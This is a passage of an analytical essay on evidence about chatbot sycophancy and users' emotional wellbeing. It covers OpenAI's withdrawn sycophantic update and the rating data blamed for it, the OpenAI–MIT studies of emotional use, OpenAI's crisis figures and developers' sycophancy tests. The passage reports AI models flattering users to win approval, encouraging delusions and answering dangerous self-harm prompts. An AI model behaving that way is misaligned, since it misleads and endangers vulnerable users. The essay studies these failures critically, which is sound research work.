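OpenAI's account of what it tested, released and withdrew is first-hand, though nobody outside the company has checked it. Its explanation of the cause is an inference, which it calls an "early assessment". Confirming it would mean training the same model without the thumbs signal and comparing the two, and neither account describes such an experiment. The thumbs data plausibly played a role, since Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour with simulated users, but OpenAI hasn't shown how large that role was. The evidence on memory is weaker still, because OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy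 worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The A/B test probably measured short-term liking quite accurately, but its results were misleading because liking was the wrong thing to measure. Cheng and colleagues' participants similarly gave higher ratings to the assistant that made them less willing to mend a relationship. The testers, who were looking for something else, knew that the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy and could compare the model with it.

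OpenAI's first remedy was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would detect flattery that users soon tire of, but not flattery they come to rely on. A user may still be satisfied after an assistant has spent six months assuring her that a quarrel was all her sister's fault. Tangermann reports in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users* that OpenAI faced a backlash when it released GPT-5 and announced that it was shutting down its older models, because some users had become attached to a warmer and more sycophantic tone. OpenAI's second account added changes that don't depend on satisfaction, including tests for sycophancy before release and a commitment to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

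The episode is strong evidence that user ratings can favour a model that its developer considers bad for users. The size of the harm is unknown because nobody has measured how the people who used the April version fared afterwards.

### Emotional conversations on ChatGPT

Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two studies of emotional use of ChatGPT, one of real conversations and one a randomised experiment. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed over 3 million conversations without any person reading them. A language model answered set questions about each one, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether ChatGPT had called the user "honey". The researchers compared a random sample of users of ChatGPT's voice mode with heavy users, who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on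 at least one day.

Emotional conversations were concentrated in a small group. Even among about 6,000 heavy users, any given emotional sign appeared rarely or never in most people's conversations. It appeared regularly among the top tenth of users for that sign, and in more than half of conversations for a few people. In a survey with 4,076 responses, a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, and those who did had more conversations in which they expressed affection or sought support.

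Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users over time. Signs of emotion in their conversations stayed level or became less common for most users, but became more common for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in these people's lives had caused the increase. Someone going through a divorce might well have more emotional conversations with ChatGPT, regardless of how it was trained.

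Chat logs can't show whether a feature changes how people behave or attracts people who already behave that way. On the platform, most of the emotional signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that a human-sounding voice makes people open up. The most likely explanation for the difference on the platform is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

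### Four weeks of daily conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment in full. The researchers asked people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

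Overall, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the study than at the start, but they spent less time with other people. The study had no control group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain either change.

Time spent using ChatGPT had the clearest association with the results. People used it for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, ranging from 1 to 28 minutes. Those who used it longer ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more prone to compulsive use, and they socialised less, even after adjusting for their starting levels.

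This part of the study is correlational, because participants decided how long to talk. If someone's partner moves out in the second week, that person may use ChatGPT more and be lonelier at the end of the month, and adjusting for loneliness on the first day doesn't remove the problem. The association was also modest. Phang and colleagues give a correlation of −0.22 between time spent and change in socialising, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation. People who socialised less at the start also used ChatGPT slightly more, which suggests that some of the association comes from isolation increasing use.

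Random assignment gives better evidence about the type of chatbot, but the results are hard to interpret because the type also affected how long people used it. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those assigned either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those assigned text, though this advantage faded with heavier use. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text, so adjusting for time could itself distort the comparison. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose their topics. All these differences were small.

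The study doesn't show that the engaging voice made people more dependent than the neutral one. At high levels of use, the neutral voice had the worse results, and its users socialised less and used the chatbot more compulsively than text users did. Fang and colleagues found that the neutral voice more often failed to offer support, so a cool manner may have drawbacks too. The researchers created both personalities with system prompts, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when a developer trains a model to be engaging.

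The participants also started with little dependence, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. People paid $100 to discuss assigned topics are quite different from the heavy users in the chat logs, and Phang and colleagues expected the assigned tasks to reduce emotional use. The study had no human comparison, so it can't show whether half an hour with ChatGPT is better or worse for a lonely person than half an hour with a friend.

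### OpenAI's figures on crisis and reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often its users show signs of serious distress, and claims about an update to GPT-5. All the figures in this table come from OpenAI.

| | Possible psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
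| Fall in undesired replies in actual use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Acceptable replies in hard automated tests, before and after | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, by clinicians' ratings | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The percentages are small but represent many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.15% of them is 750,000 people. Their conversations don't show that ChatGPT made them ill or dependent, since people in distress may turn to it for the same reasons they turn to anyone else.

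OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially, because rare events are hard to count. If 15 users in 10,000 are at risk, a detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would flag 23 or 24 people, including about ten who are not at risk. A slightly different detector could nearly halve the estimate or raise it sharply.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped train and test the model by writing example replies, rating the replies of different models or advising on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour, similar to the rubrics in medical training. It checked them with outside experts and used them to teach and measure the model. OpenAI doesn't explain how much of the improvement came from the clinicians' example replies and how much from reinforcement learning, so the update is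 poor evidence about either method by itself.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. In the desired reply, the assistant thanks them, explains that it is there to add to the good things other people give them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. A reward based on that user's thumbs-up might well have favoured a reply that only expressed pleasure, so somebody had to decide that a good answer should point the user back towards other people.

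The claimed improvement is hard to assess. OpenAI gives the percentage fall in bad replies in actual use, but not the rates before and after, so a fall of 65% could mean from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The automated tests use conversations chosen because they were likely to produce bad replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives more detailed test scores, including a rise from 0.273 to 0.926 on mental health. That is about 90% fewer failures, while clinicians found 39% fewer. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the automated tests compared the update with an earlier GPT-5 and the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. Even so, a large gain on tests that apply the same guides as the training should count for less than one found by independent judges.

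The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 71 to 77% of the time, close to the 73% agreement rate among InstructGPT's labellers. They may well have judged the replies more wisely than crowdworkers would, but they didn't provide a single professional standard.

### Newer models

The 2026 system cards, which are developers' safety reports on new models, mostly describe further progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports improvements over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. OpenAI tested these with simulated users who respond to the model and try to draw it into bad replies over a long exchange. OpenAI had acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations, and a test that adapts to the model's replies checks this better than a fixed transcript.

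The score is the share of the assistant's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. Even if 98% of messages comply, about 45% of conversations with 30 replies would contain at least one that doesn't, assuming failures are independent. OpenAI notes that it deliberately made these tests difficult, so their error rates don't represent ordinary use.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, performs about as well on user wellbeing as Claude Opus 4.8. It also found that the new model's replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable for reducing harm. Anthropic described its efforts to reduce sycophancy in an earlier post on user wellbeing, reporting that its Claude 4.5 models, from 2025, scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on tests of sycophancy and of encouraging users' delusions. It has released Petri, the automated tool it used, so outsiders can run such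 tests.

Developers reported all of these results themselves, each using its own tests, so the results can't show whether Claude is less sycophantic than ChatGPT. But developers who measure sycophancy and train against it report lower rates, which suggests that training on preferences doesn't inevitably produce it.

Outside tests have found worse results, although they measure other things. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that GPT-5 answered some dangerous prompts that GPT-4o had refused, including some about methods of self-harm and disordered eating. GPT-5 added warnings, but often put them right next to the dangerous information. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 had reduced less-than-ideal replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. Both claims can be true, because a model may improve on its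 developer's typical cases while getting worse on prompts chosen by a campaign group. The triage tests of ChatGPT Health likewise found inconsistent suicide alerts in a product that OpenAI had released with safeguards.

Simulated users may also write differently from real ones. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) compare safety tests with 20,000 real mental health conversations. They point out that nobody knows how closely the small, simulated test sets in common use match the language of real users. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which has a commercial interest in the result, but companies like it are also among the few places where researchers can get such conversations.

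### Missing outcomes and private data

Chat logs usually end before the user's outcome is known. Suppose a woman writes to ChatGPT about suicide every night for two weeks and then stops. She may have recovered, started seeing a therapist, switched to Claude, or died, and the log would look the same. To judge the assistant's effect, researchers would need to know both what happened to her and how similar people fared without the assistant. Even then, the people they compared her with might differ from her in ways the log doesn't record.

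The cases that become public are also a selected sample. OpenAI reports that a court has combined mental health lawsuits over ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. Court cases can expose serious failures that an average would hide. But people don't sue when a chatbot helps them, for example by encouraging them to call a friend, so the number of lawsuits can't show whether harms outnumber benefits.

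User preferences can miss rare cases altogether. OpenAI tested safety summaries, a feature meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge gradually across messages, and found that in everyday chats users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. This is reassuring about side effects, but it also means that a developer who compared only everyday chats would see no reason to add the feature, even if it saved lives in the few conversations where it mattered.

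The companies hold most of the data that could answer these questions. Tangermann reports that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argues that people deserve more than a company's word that it has dealt with safety problems. Privacy is an obstacle to sharing conversations, and Phang and colleagues also think users should opt in to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. But a company could ask for consent, randomly assign volunteers to two versions of an assistant, and let independent researchers follow them up. If 0.15% of volunteers came to serious harm with one version and half as many did with the other, reliably detecting the difference would take about 31,000 people in each group. Few universities could recruit 62,000 people for a study of chatbots, but that is about one in 8,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025.
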